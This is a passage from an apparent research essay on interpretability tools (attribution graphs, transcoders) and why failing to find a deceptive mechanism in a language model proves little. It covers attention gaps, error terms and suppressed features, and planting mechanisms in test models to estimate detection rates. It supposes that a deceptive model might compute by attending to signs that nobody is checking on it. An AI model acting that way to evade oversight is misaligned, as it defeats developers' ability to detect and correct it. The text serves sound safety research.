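This would test mechanisms as well as outputs, and it would probably have caught the feature that memorised p. But training can include only a sample of the possible swaps and prompts, so it would show only that the mechanisms usually agree. A claim that a mechanism is absent covers every prompt, so it also needs a bound on the remaining disagreement. Barez and colleagues list as future work a theory that bounds how far the two computations can differ, given how well the surrogate reconstructs the original.

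When researchers find no mechanism, they also have nothing to intervene on. One successful intervention can establish that a mechanism exists, but researchers can conclude that it is absent only if they have searched every place it could be. Ameisen and colleagues describe several places their graphs do not cover.

Attention is the largest gap in what these graphs explain. After a story about "Aunt Sally", Haiku completes a later "Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally" but not why the model attended to that word. When a multiple-choice question asks when the Second World War ended, Haiku picks "(B) 1945". The graph shows only that Haiku copied the letter B from the right option, not how it knew which option was right. A deceptive model might well do the important part of its computation in the same way, by attending to signs that nobody is checking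 on it.

Error terms can hide a mechanism completely. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a scrambled request for password-stealing software, it refused, but almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term, so they could not trace where the refusal came from. Transcoders do worst on unusual prompts like this one, and a harmful mechanism that testing has missed is likely to depend on unusual prompts.

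Some mechanisms work by keeping a feature off. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and its features for familiar names suppress them. A graph normally shows only active features, so it leaves out the suppressed ones, even though the model can invent an answer because they are off. Ameisen and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin, but they had to suspect what they were looking for first.

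A mechanism can also be present in the graph but go unrecognised. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. The model's tendency to produce that word was divided among many narrower features. Deception is a much vaguer concept, so a search for a single "deception" feature could fail even if the transcoder had captured every part of the mechanism.

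Experiments by Mao and colleagues show how much a negative result can depend on the set-up. They use "no detectable signal" to mean only that they detected no effect in the MLP part of the computation they traced. The mechanism for extracting facts became detectable in the same 0.6-billion-parameter model when they gave it the prompts of a different memory system. In an 8-billion-parameter model, switching off 100 features instead of ten raised the measured effect from 22 to 36 percentage points. A test that removes only a few features can therefore make a mechanism spread over many look weak or absent.

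How much a search that finds nothing should reassure a developer depends on how often the search detects a mechanism that is there. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains a deceptive mechanism, and the search never raises false alarms. If the search detects half of such mechanisms, a negative result lowers the chance to about 5%. If it detects 98% of them, the chance falls to about 0.2%.

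Researchers could estimate the detection rate by planting mechanisms in test models and giving the models to a team that doesn't know which ones are altered. If the team found the planted mechanism in 59 out of 59 altered models, the developer could be 95% confident that the search detects at least 95% of mechanisms like those. The test wouldn't show whether a mechanism that arose in ordinary training would resemble the planted ones.
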